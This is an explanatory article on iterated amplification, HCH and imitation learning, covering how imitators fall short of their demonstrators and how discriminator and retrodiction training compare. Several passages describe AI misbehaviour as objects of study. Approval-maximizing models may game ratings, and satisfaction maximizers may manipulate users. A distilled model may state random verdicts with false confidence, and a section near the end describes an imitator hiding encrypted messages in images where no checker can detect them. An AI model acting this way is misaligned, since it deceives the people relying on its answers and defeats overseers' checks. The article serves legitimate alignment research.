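# Iterated amplification and distillation with imperfect imitations of humans

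## What iterated amplification is and where it relies on imitating people

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training AI systems on tasks that people can't do or judge without help. A person works on a question together with several copies of an AI model. A new model then learns to produce the group's answers quickly and on its own. Copies of the new model replace the old ones, and the procedure repeats on harder questions. Researchers often call it IDA, for iterated distillation and amplification.

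Paul Christiano developed iterated amplification in a series of essays and, while at OpenAI, in a paper with two colleagues. *Iterated Amplification* (Christiano, 2018), the sequence that collects the essays, presents it as a general outline into which a designer can substitute different algorithms, so the name covers a family of schemes. The proposal is part of scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system, and researchers in that field still refer to it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) lists it beside debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a judge. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes a method, partly inspired by iterated amplification, that breaks a user's large task into a tree of small choices.

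Iterated amplification is motivated by a shortage of training signals. A learning system needs some measure of how well it is doing. A program can compute one for a few tasks, such as the score in a game of Go, and a person can supply one for others by labelling images or rating a robot's attempts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the security of a large computer network as a task where neither source works, because it is too complicated for anyone to perform or judge. The usual alternative is a convenient proxy, but *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives a reason to distrust proxies. User-reported satisfaction may track long-term benefit to society fairly well, but a system that maximizes it may manipulate users into giving high ratings.

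Iterated amplification assumes that a person who cannot do a whole task can still identify its parts and do the smallest ones herself. For example, nobody can vouch for a whole computer network, but a person can split the problem of defending it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and the interaction between them. She can also tell whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious.

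### The loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person and X for the model. In the amplification step, H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, and passes it to a copy of X. She reads the reply and asks another. After a fixed number of subquestions, she writes her own answer to the original question. H and the copies of X together form the amplified system, Amplifyᴴ(X). This system is slow, since every question takes many calls to the model and some of a person's time. In the distillation step, X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers until it can produce such answers in one call. The amplified system is the *demonstrator*, meaning the person, alone or with AI helpers, whose behaviour the model must reproduce. X is the *imitator*.

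Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transit system. Suppose X can already answer narrow questions, such as which design costs more to build. In the first round, H is asked which design is cheaper overall. She asks X about construction, maintenance over the years, and disruption from the project, then weighs the three answers and writes a conclusion. She works out which design is more useful and which carries worse risks in the same way, each time from three narrow answers. Distillation then produces a new model that answers the three broader questions directly. In the second round, H is asked which design is better overall. She asks the new model about usefulness, cost and risk and combines its answers. A second distillation produces a model that compares the designs in a single call.

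That one call stands in for nine narrow answers and four steps in which H weighs answers. Because H asks three subquestions at a time, each further round triples the number of narrow answers a call stands in for, which is why Christiano and colleagues describe the end product as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The weighing matters as much as the facts because it involves value judgments, such as how many months of torn-up streets a lower maintenance bill is worth, and H never writes down a rule for these. The hope is that X learns such judgments from her answers while it learns to answer competently.

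X can start by answering at random. H gets nothing useful from it at first, so she answers the questions she can manage alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H then does slightly better with X's help than without it, and X learns from the improved answers. Describing this process in rounds is a simplification. In the actual procedure, H answers questions while X trains, so the target X is learning to match keeps improving. For this to work, a group of copies of X under H's direction has to outperform a single copy, though the margin can be small. Ten copies that together do 10% better than one would still provide a useful signal.

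H cannot take part in every training example, so Christiano and colleagues train another model, H′, to predict which subquestions she would ask and how she would combine the replies. H′ then takes her place in generating the data from which X learns. The scheme therefore imitates people twice, since H′ copies how the person coordinates and X copies the answers of the whole group. Training compares only the answers, so it does not determine how X arrives at them. After training, X answers without the tree of subquestions and may reach the same conclusions by shortcuts of its own. Christiano and colleagues count this as an advantage, because splitting a problem into pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it.

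### HCH

If every distillation step were perfect, the loop would converge on what Christiano calls HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines a man named Hugh with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this the best precise specification he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he granted that it has plenty of problems.

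Whether the recursion produces an answer depends on how Hugh uses it. If he passes each question on unchanged, the recursion never ends and nobody does any work. A commenter on the essay, Vaniver, describes a strategy that does end. Hugh wants to prove a conjecture and sees that three lemmas would be enough, so he asks for each separately. The copy working on the first lemma needs three smaller ones. The copy that receives the first of those proves it directly, and each copy returns its proof to the one that asked. Another commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that the definition of HCH may have several solutions, some of them strange, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano agreed that HCH has no unique definition when the chain of questions never ends, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

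He was more hopeful about its power. He was asked what ten levels of people could do if each person had one day and could ask the level below ten questions. He guessed that they could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, and added that most people are less optimistic. (Ten such levels add up to about 1.1 billion days of work.) cousin_it replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus.

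Nobody can build HCH. Hubinger (2020) notes in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that the loop reaches it only with a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take unlimited training data, an infinitely large model and unlimited training time. Anything a laboratory could build would be closer to Christiano's variant HCHᴾ, in which a particular prediction algorithm P predicts what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ, so the imperfect predictor is at every node of the tree. By definition, HCHᴾ can be no more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition was that it is probably less capable.

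### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

The loop closely resembles the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. As Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero*, the program starts with a neural network that has no knowledge of the game. It plays against itself by combining the network with a search through possible continuations, then trains the network to predict the moves and the eventual winner. The improved network makes the next round of search stronger, and the cycle repeats. After three days, the program won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The search is the amplification step, since it calls the network many times to find better moves than the network would propose alone. Training the network on those moves is the distillation step.

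In Go, though, the rules determine who won, and those results correct the network's estimates however far they drift. Iterated amplification has no such score, and Christiano and colleagues name this as the key difference between their method and related game-playing methods. The standard for a good answer about transit designs is implicit only in how H combines the replies.

Eliezer Yudkowsky pressed this point in a critique that MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published together with Christiano's replies. He imagined a Go network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs. A naive designer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 passes, runs the second network for longer, and repeats the process. If the original network cannot keep improving however long it runs, the series stalls, and there is no outside measure to correct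 it. Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting the person think for arbitrarily long, but he did not think this a strong objection, because he expects that people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even if each had only a short time. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the person being imitated and on how faithfully the copies reproduce her.

The comparison is misleading in another way. Alex Mennen (2018) remarks in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor* that people often measure a Go program's success on a single axis, without distinguishing its capability from its alignment. An adviser on transit policy, however, can be skilled and still serve the wrong ends.

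### Why copy people

Distillation can train the model either to produce the same output as the amplified system (*imitative amplification*) or to produce outputs that the amplified system rates highly (*approval-based amplification*). In the second case the amplified system acts as an *overseer*, meaning the person or system that supplies the training signal. Hubinger shows that the limit of imitative amplification is HCH, a tree of people, while the limit of approval-based amplification is in general a tree in which people alternate with models that maximize approval. Those models may game the ratings. One advantage of approval-based amplification is that judging an answer is often easier than writing one.

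The simplest form of imitation is an agent that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Christiano calls this agent a copycat in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. Its main advantage is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". A copycat will not plot to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place, and one can be confident of this without a theory of values or a way to see inside the machine. One objection is that a copy of a person is no better at the task than the person. Christiano's answer is to have the machine imitate a person who already has AI help. Imitative amplification repeats this step many times.

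Even Yudkowsky found this the most interesting part of the proposal. He wrote that an exact imitation of a person would have that person's alignment, and that nobody can say the same of a system that learns to maximize the person's approval. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend the general idea in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They answer six arguments that an advanced learner trained to imitate people would threaten humanity with extinction, and conclude that it likely would not cause extinction. But a model that poses no such threat could still be a poor or untrustworthy copy of the person whose judgment the scheme depends on.

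### Two ways to fall short

An imitator can fail to match its demonstrator in competence or in alignment. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI system A aligned with a person H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability, so an assistant who buys apples because he believes H likes them is aligned even if H prefers oranges. In the transit example, an imitator that overlooks a maintenance cost H would have caught has lost competence. An imitator that finds every cost H would have found but skews the totals to favour a particular builder has lost alignment. Users can often manage a loss of competence by giving the system easier work, but a loss of alignment gets worse as the system becomes more able.

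The line between misalignment and honest mistakes is not always clear. Christiano calls his definition of alignment extremely imprecise, and says it may be meaningless for very weak systems, which may not even be able to recognize H. He also says that an aligned assistant could mistakenly build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. This would be a remote worry in most settings, but in iterated amplification each model helps train its successor, so an honest mistake in one round can lead to a model with different aims in the next.

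Exact copying would avoid both kinds of loss, but neither side of the MIRI exchange believes it is feasible. Yudkowsky argued that imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a program that could beat the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his, and a person, though far cleverer than a pocket calculator, cannot imitate one without pencil and paper. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation is implausible, but said his approach does not depend on it. Copying also falls short in the loop's own training, as in the toy experiments of 2018, where X always scored below the system it was copying.

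The guarantee that made the copycat attractive therefore does not directly carry over to imperfect imitations. "Do what the person would do" is a clear instruction only if the machine can follow it. When it can't, it is unclear what training rewards. For example, a robot too slow to stack blocks as a person does might score best by copying the person's failures. Choosing another training target, or changing how the person works, may make the best available copy a useful one. Yudkowsky asked how fast alignment degrades as the imitation becomes less exact. For a scheme that runs over many rounds, the answer also depends on whether many weaker copies together can still do the hard work that HCH was supposed to do, and on whether errors shrink or grow from one round to the next.

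## What happens when an imitator cannot do what the person does

In *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, Christiano imagines a robot that learns to stack blocks by copying a person. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about 3 seconds. In the other 5%, the pile collapses after she adds the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can also let the pile collapse, and its failures look almost exactly like hers.

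Anyone who wanted the blocks stacked would want the robot to stack them slowly. But the person never stacks them slowly, and her stack sometimes collapses, so a collapse counts as a more faithful imitation than a slow success. Christiano claims that for many natural definitions of the "best" imitation, the best robot fails every time. He names three: the robot most likely to do the same thing as the person, the robot whose behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from hers (a standard measure explained below), and the robot hardest to tell apart from her. He doesn't work any of them out, but his example includes enough numbers to do so.

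### What each measure of likeness rewards

A trial can end in a fast success, a slow success or a collapse. The person's probabilities for these outcomes are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. Let r be the share of trials in which the robot stacks slowly. It fails in the rest, so its probabilities are 0, r and 1 − r. The calculations that follow use Christiano's figures but are not his.

The chance of a match is the easiest measure to compute. If the person and the robot each do one trial, a collapse is the only outcome they can share, and the chance that both collapse is 0.05 × (1 − r). A robot that always fails scores highest on this measure, at 5%, while one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials scores 0.25%.

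The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions P and Q. KL(P‖Q) is the average, over outcomes drawn from P, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely each outcome is under P than under Q. It is measured in nats, and it is zero when the distributions are identical and infinite when P can produce an outcome that is impossible under Q. KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) can differ, so there are two versions to check.

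KL(robot‖human) averages over the robot's outcomes. Because the person never stacks slowly, the divergence is infinite if the robot has any chance of doing so. It is finite only at r = 0, where it equals ln 20, or about 3.0 nats. Frequent slow success would score worse than constant failure even if the person stacked slowly once in a thousand trials, in place of a fast success. A robot that stacked slowly in 95% of trials would then score 6.51 nats, more than double the score for constant failure. The robot with the lowest score would stack slowly in about 2% of trials, because the divergence is lowest when the robot keeps the person's own proportions among the outcomes it can produce, which here are 50 collapses for every slow success.

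KL(human‖robot) averages over the person's outcomes. She usually succeeds fast and the robot never can, so the divergence is infinite for every r and gives no guidance on which r to choose. If the robot has some tiny chance of a fast success, say 0.001, the divergence is finite. It is about 6.36 nats at r = 0 and 6.51 at r = 0.949, where the robot fails exactly as often as the person does. Constant failure still scores better, but only by 0.15 nats, because nearly all of the penalty comes from the fast successes, which the robot can't match whatever it does in its other trials.

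Most training uses this second version. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, show that supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary way of training a language model on worked examples, minimizes the divergence from the demonstrator to the model. The opposite direction is harder to use because nobody knows how likely the demonstrator was to produce a given output, so the usual solution is to train a second model to distinguish the demonstrator's outputs from the first model's. Christiano's argument is therefore numerically weakest for the most common kind of training. But a score that hardly changes with r also does little to steer the robot towards success.

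The two remaining measures are symmetric. *Total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It is 0.95 for every r up to 0.95 and rises after that. At a distance of 0.95, a judge who knows both distributions and sees one trial, equally likely to come from either, can identify its source 97.5% of the time, whether the robot always fails or succeeds slowly in 95% of trials. *Jensen–Shannon divergence* averages the KL divergence of each distribution from an equal mixture of the two, which keeps it finite. It is 0.593 nats at r = 0 and 0.658 at r = 0.95, out of a maximum of 0.693.

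| Measure | Always fails (r = 0) | Stacks slowly in about 95% of trials | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a match (higher is better) | 5% | 0.25% | Failing |
| KL(robot‖human), nats | 3.0 | Infinite | Failing |
| KL(human‖robot), nats, with a 0.001 chance of fast success | 6.36 | 6.51 | Failing, narrowly |
| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 | Neither |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence, nats | 0.593 | 0.658 | Failing |

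Christiano's claim is therefore right for the chance of a match and for KL(robot‖human), and right by a smaller margin for Jensen–Shannon divergence. For KL(human‖robot), the margin is so small that other features of the training could easily decide the outcome. Under his third definition, the difficulty of telling robot and person apart, whether the claim holds depends on how one measures that difficulty, and with total variation the robot does not have to fail. But none of the five measures rewards the robot for stacking blocks slowly, the one useful thing it can do.

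### Leaving speed out

The trouble disappears if the comparison ignores speed. Fast and slow successes then become a single outcome, "stacked", with probability 0.95 for the person and r for the robot. At r = 0.95 the two distributions are identical, so both KL divergences, total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence all fall to zero. (The chance of a match is highest at r = 1, because it rewards always doing whatever the person does most often.)

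But somebody has to decide that speed doesn't matter. If the blocks arrive on a conveyor belt every 5 seconds, a 10-second stack is a failure. The robot can't learn from the demonstrations whether speed matters, because the person is fast either way.

A commenter on Christiano's argument proposed a subtler fix, the Wasserstein distance. Given a distance between each pair of outcomes, it measures the least total distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If a slow success is closer to a fast one than a collapse is, the best robot stacks slowly in 95% of trials, as one would hope. But the designer chooses the distances between outcomes, and a choice that looks reasonable can give a bad result. Suppose she uses the difference in duration between two trials, and a collapse takes 2 seconds. A collapse is then 1 second away from the person's usual performance and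 a slow success is 7 seconds away, so the best robot is again the one that always fails.

In 2016, jessicat's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* discussed this kind of fix in general terms and suggested that the score should emphasize the aspects of an imitation that people care about more. In one example, a person answers a question by writing down a number. The predictor learns only the average and spread of the person's answers, then draws its own answer from a bell curve with the same average and spread. Another version assumes the person pursues a goal but makes occasional mistakes. The machine infers the goal from the person's actions, then pursues it with a similar amount of noise. Designers can also add a partial score of this kind to a full one.

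She was unsure whether any of this was safe. When the machine doesn't do the task as a person would, it might act dangerously, for instance by satisfying an inferred goal in an extreme way the person would never choose. She hoped that the errors in a crude model of the person would be harmless, and wanted someone to check whether such a model could behave badly in a realistic case.

For block stacking, a designer can list the features that matter in a minute or two. The transit example is much harder. An imitator that can't reproduce H's full comparison of two designs might be scored only on which design it recommends, but then a lucky guess scores as well as a well-reasoned recommendation, and the score ignores H's warning about a risky tunnel. Copying appealed to Christiano partly because H never has to write down what matters in an answer, but a designer has to decide what matters when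 choosing which features to leave out of the scoring.

### Cohen's reply

Michael Cohen, who later wrote the defence of imitation learning with Marcus Hutter, did not see why good prediction would fail here. His ideal imitator is a Bayesian predictor. It starts with many hypotheses about how the person behaves, raises the probability of those that predict her actions well, and acts by sampling from its predictions. He accepted that an imitator with too little data, or with a poor approximation to ideal prediction, could go wrong as the robot does. But he thought a good predictor learns every human skill that it is able to learn. He regarded the further complaint, that we would like the machine to get the job done some other way, as merely a wish for safe artificial general intelligence.

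Whether this solves the robot's problem depends on what is limiting the robot. If the limit is in the arm, a perfect predictor would correctly predict the person's quick movements and send them to an arm that can't perform them, and the robot would drop the blocks. Christiano's remedy, described on Arbital, is to have the person operate the robot by remote control, so that her actions take the same form as the machine's. The slow arm then limits her too. Cohen is right in this version of the example, because her demonstrations will show slow stacking and a good predictor will copy it.

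Now suppose the limit is in what the model can learn. Another participant in the discussion listed ways this can happen even when the machine is physically capable: the model may be too small, it may have too little data, training may settle on a mediocre solution, or the model may have learned from a robot's own play, without any examples resembling the human technique. If fast stacking is beyond what the model can learn, Cohen's claim is still true, but it no longer helps. The person has two behaviours, and the robot can learn only the collapse. Slow stacking isn't one of her behaviours, so training the robot to predict her gives it no incentive to learn it.

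Cohen's design for a human imitator hands a decision back to the person whenever its expected information gain from her next action exceeds a threshold, ε. When the imitator acts alone, its KL divergence from her true behaviour is less than ε divided by the probability it assigns to the true hypothesis about her. This bound is useful only if the true hypothesis is among those the imitator can consider. Otherwise that probability is zero and the bound guarantees nothing. Worse, the imitator could become almost certain of the best of its wrong hypotheses, have no further expected information gain, and stop handing decisions back. Cohen and Hutter make a similar assumption when they defend imitation as safe, since they expect that an advanced imitator "will likely imitate humans well".

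So Cohen and Christiano disagree mainly about what to conclude from the robot example. Christiano agrees that the person never stacks slowly, and says this is why nobody should even want a guarantee that the machine only does what she would do. Cohen's conclusion is that a user who wants slow stacking is asking for more than imitation. For someone building iterated amplification, restricting the machine to what she would do is a practical defect, because H needs usable answers from X to produce the next round of training data.

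### Why later rounds make it worse

Christiano's worry applies even if a model is large enough to do whatever a person can do, as he explained in an exchange with Wei Dai, another critic of the scheme. *Against mimicry*, he wrote, was mostly about imitating an *amplified* agent. Wei Dai pointed out that, as a result, the model must eventually run out of capacity if one keeps amplifying and distilling.

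In the transit example, each round triples the number of narrow answers that one call stands in for, so the number reaches 59,049 after ten rounds. The model can find shortcuts instead of doing all that work, and for some questions the shortcuts may be very good. Designers can also use a larger model each time. But distillation is supposed to yield a fast model, and no fixed network can keep up with a target that represents three times as much work every round. No matter how well the model imitated H alone, at some point it will face answers that it can't work out.

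The model's behavior then depends, again, on the measure of likeness. Suppose the amplified system always gives a definite verdict on which transit design is better, but the model can't predict which and considers each equally likely. Under KL(amplified system‖model), the score that ordinary training uses, the model's best policy is to pick a design at random and write up the verdict as confidently as the amplified system would. The divergence is then ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, per question. An honest partial answer, saying that the choice depends on maintenance costs the model can't estimate, would be far more useful to H. But like the slow stack, it is something the imitated system never produces, so any probability the model gives it makes the score worse.

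If the amplified system itself declines to answer 5% of the time, KL(model‖amplified system) again favours constant failure. The model can copy a refusal perfectly, but any guess might be a verdict that the amplified system would never give, so the divergence is finite only when the model refuses every question. The chance of a match instead favours guessing, since a guess matches the amplified system's verdict 47.5% of the time and a refusal matches only 5% of the time.

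Wei Dai also asked how a model would use its limited capacity. A machine that pursues its own goal can study people in as much detail as the goal requires. An imitator has to reproduce the whole person, including stray memories triggered by an image and error tendencies that come from human physiology, and he saw no way to direct its capacity towards the person's values and strategic reasoning. Cohen thought the model would lose the quirks first, and he considered that loss harmless. He reasoned that a person's behaviour at work mostly follows from the task and her approach to it, so a predictor has to get those right. Neither had measurements, but researchers have since begun to measure how well models predict particular people.

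### How closely current models predict people

In this research, a *digital twin* is a language model that is given many of one person's answers and then answers new questions as that person. The best-known public data set, Twin-2K-500, holds more than 500 answers from each of about 2,000 people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) reports an accuracy of 71.7% for its original twins, which is about 87.7% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own earlier answers. These figures imply that people's own accuracy is about 82%, so even a perfect copy of a person would not score 100%.

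In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the original participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, and the twins did much less well. Each answer's score was one minus its distance from the person's answer, as a fraction of the scale's range, so a 6 where the person gave a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 that the same language model scored with no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. A model given only 14 demographic facts scored 0.746, statistically indistinguishable from the full twin. Across participants, the correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged about 0.20, compared with 0.145 using demographics alone.

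So the twins mostly captured what people of a certain kind tend to say. Peng and colleagues list stereotyping and excessive rationality among the distortions they found. This fits Cohen's expectation that an imitator loses individual detail first, but that loss may not be harmless. For example, H may differ from the average person of her age and income on how many months of torn-up streets a lower maintenance bill is worth. However, the twins only had information about their person in a prompt, whereas H′, the model that stands in for H during training, would learn from many examples of her doing the task it has to copy.

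Training on human behaviour does help. Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a language model called Chiron on questionnaires, personal writing and experiments, partly by having it predict answers withheld from a person's record. Across 29 domains its mean accuracy was 0.504, while leading general-purpose models scored between 0.393 and 0.418. Chiron's advantage extended to new people and to domains left out of its prediction training. Ye and colleagues attribute the general-purpose models' lower accuracy to ordinary fine-tuning, which rewards answers that annotators find helpful or socially desirable and does not require a model to preserve the differences between individuals. If they are right, much of the shortfall comes from the training target rather than a lack of capacity. Even so, a model built for this purpose reached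 only about 50%. Most of these answers concern attitudes and personality, and the way a person splits up an engineering question may be easier or harder to predict.

Centaur, a model of behaviour in psychology experiments, comes closer to testing how people carry out tasks. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. They used ordinary training and scored the model only on the participants' responses. On new participants, Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for plain Llama and 0.56 for specialized cognitive models (lower is better). This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to the choice a participant made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the cognitive models.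 Centaur also beat Llama on logical reasoning, which was not in the training data, but it typically gave people's answers there a probability of only about 19%. Percentages from different experiments are not directly comparable, because the number of possible answers varies.

Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and found its short-term memory and reaction times considerably different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Science (2025) reported critics' complaints that it recalls too many digits and responds with superhuman speed. A scheme that needs competent answers could tolerate these failures, because Centaur differs from people here by being too good. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of cognition. That matters to psychologists,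 but distillation doesn't require X to reach its answers the way H does.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) raises a problem that bears more directly on distillation. It distinguishes predicting a person's next choice, given everything she has done so far, from producing a whole run of choices alone. Suppose a participant chooses between two options over 100 trials, and midway the better option becomes the worse one. She notices after a few trials and switches for good. A program that always predicts she will repeat her last choice is wrong only once. Playing alone, the same program picks one option and never switches, so it fails to adapt to the change, which is what the task is meant to test.

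Centaur showed a milder version of this. On such a task it predicted choices better than plain Llama, but when it played alone it adapted less well after the reversal, and in some runs it didn't adapt at all. The comparison data came from a standard model of human learning, not from live participants. On another task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left, Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect when it played alone. Binz and colleagues had reported that its total rewards and level of exploration on the same task were close to people's. Both results can be true, since a player may earn a similar total reward without varying its exploration as people do.

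Sun and van der Schaar describe the underlying difficulty as a general weakness of copying from examples, in which the model trains on situations the demonstrator reached but then has to act in situations it reaches itself. The distilled model X faces this difficulty whenever it writes a long answer, because each sentence has to follow from X's own earlier sentences rather than H's.

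## Training an imitator against a discriminator

X can practice continuing from its own sentences by writing whole answers during training. A second model, the *discriminator*, learns to distinguish these answers from H's, while X, the *generator*, learns to produce answers that the discriminator classifies as hers. Training the discriminator requires only samples of H's answers, not their probabilities.

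### The game and where it ends

Each round of training begins with a question, the demonstrator's answer and the generator's answer. The discriminator gives each answer x a number D(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x came from the demonstrator. Its loss is −ln D(x) on the demonstrator's answer and −ln(1 − D(x)) on the generator's. A score of 0.9 therefore gives a loss of 0.11 if the demonstrator wrote the answer and 2.30 if the generator did. Training adjusts the discriminator to reduce this loss, then adjusts the generator to produce high-scoring answers more often.

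Let p(x) be the probability that the demonstrator gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the generator does. Answer x adds −p(x) ln D(x) − q(x) ln(1 − D(x)) to the discriminator's average loss. This is lowest where p(x)/D(x) = q(x)/(1 − D(x)), so the best possible discriminator is

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi et al., 2026) gives an example with two kinds of response, A and B. The demonstrator gives A 80% of the time and the generator gives it 20%. The best discriminator then scores A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, so the generator gains by giving A more often. Once the generator also gives A 80% of the time, both scores are 0.5 and it has nothing more to gain. The designer wants this equilibrium, in which the two distributions are equal and the discriminator can only guess.

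The best discriminator's loss is 2 ln 2 minus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the generator's and demonstrator's distributions. A generator that maximizes this loss therefore minimizes the divergence, even if it can't match the demonstrator. By this measure, the block-stacking robot did best by always failing. The discriminator's score, D, is 1 for a fast success, which only the person achieves, and 0 for a slow one, which only the robot achieves. For a collapse, D is 0.5 if the robot fails exactly as often as the person and 0.048 if it always fails. Since even 0.048 is better than the 0 for a slow success, the robot keeps dropping the blocks. At this equilibrium, the discriminator can still nearly always tell the robot from the person.

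Recent systems replace the probability with a score that can take any value. Ma and colleagues prove that the best such score is ln(p(x)/q(x)), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given question. If the discriminator stays optimal, a small step that raises the generator's average score also reduces KL(generator‖demonstrator). KL in this direction penalized slow stacking without limit, so Christiano's argument against mimicry applies more strongly to adversarial training than to ordinary fine-tuning.

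The two directions differently affect a model that can copy only part of the demonstrator's behaviour. *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that ordinary fine-tuning spreads the model's probability over everything the demonstrator does, while the opposite direction concentrates it on a part. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a toy experiment. The demonstrator picks digits from 0 to 9 according to a distribution with several peaks, and the imitator can produce only a single bell curve. Fine-tuning gives a wide curve that covers all the peaks and the gaps between them, while adversarial training gives a narrow curve on a peak the imitator can reach.

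This can help or hurt iterated amplification. If H justifies her transit recommendations in several ways and X can reproduce only one, an X that reliably uses that one is better than an X that mixes them all incoherently. But if X can copy only H's refusals, adversarial training again favours an X that refuses every question.

### From apprenticeship learning to alignment research

The idea of training an imitator against a discriminator predates the neural networks now used to do it. In 2004, Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published a method of apprenticeship learning in which an algorithm finds a scoring rule, a weighted sum of features, that ranks the expert above every policy the learner has tried so far. The learner then trains a new policy to score well under that rule, and the process repeats. Christiano pointed out that the scoring rule serves as a classifier that distinguishes the expert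 from the learner.

In 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which the generator and discriminator are both neural networks. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) connected these networks to imitation learning. Earlier methods first inferred what the expert was trying to achieve and then trained a policy to achieve it. Ho and Ermon's method goes directly from the expert's behaviour to a policy. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* says that this method learns more robust control of movement from fewer demonstrations than plain copying, but is "inherently mode-seeking and more difficult to train".

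Alignment researchers took up the idea at about the same time. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a scheme in which an evaluator plays the discriminator's role, but the demonstrator cooperates with the imitator.

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues listed "robust human imitation" among eight open problems. They wanted a measurable objective on which better imitations of a person score higher. In their formal version, a system A has seen many of a person's earlier answers and must answer a question as she would. They asked how to train A with a statistical guarantee that it will eventually give good answers reliably. One candidate method was to train A against a discriminator B. They objected that B might be too weak. If B can judge grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical sentences, but the training doesn't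 push it to write correct ones.

### Sudoku puzzles and pictures of cats

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares the discriminator with another way of scoring an imitator, using two examples.

In the first case, people always solve the Sudoku puzzles and the imitator can't solve any. The discriminator can check, without solving the puzzles itself, that each row, column and box of a completed grid contains every digit once, and attribute any grid that fails to the imitator. The designer then sees that the imitation is bad and knows not to rely on it. She doesn't get a better one, since an imitator that can't solve Sudoku is in the same position as the robot.

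In the second example, people produce photographs of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photographs with messages hidden in them. Taylor and colleagues use a version of this example to show that a more intelligent checker may not help. The lowest-order bits of a picture, which barely affect how it looks, would normally be random. The imitator replaces them with a message encrypted so that only a third party can read it. Without the third party's private key, these bits look random. The imitator's pictures and the human ones therefore have different distributions, but no discriminator can compute the difference in practice, so every picture scores about 0.5 and training never corrects the imitator.

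The alternative to a discriminator is *retrodiction*. The imitator assigns probabilities to the possible answers, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the answer the person wrote. Suppose the lowest-order bits of a picture amount to 1,000 coin flips. An imitator that hides nothing gives every pattern of these bits a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and scores −693 nats. An imitator that reserves half its probability for a small set of patterns carrying messages has to halve the probability of all the others, so it loses 0.69 nats on almost every human picture. For this reason, Arbital lists "no steganography problem" (steganography is the hiding of messages) as the advantage of retrodiction. The advantage depends on how often the imitator hides messages. Hiding one in a millionth of its pictures lowers its score by about a millionth of a nat per picture, and detecting so small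 a loss would take an enormous number of samples. Yudkowsky raised a similar worry about predictors that assign a little probability to bad outputs.

Retrodiction has its own weakness, because its score doesn't show how good an imitator is unless we already know how predictable the person is. Suppose a Sudoku grid has 50 empty cells and the imitator gives each digit a probability of 1/9 in each cell. It scores about −110 nats, which is very bad for a puzzle with only one solution. But an excellent imitator could get the same score on a paragraph of free writing, because the person could have phrased the paragraph in many ways.

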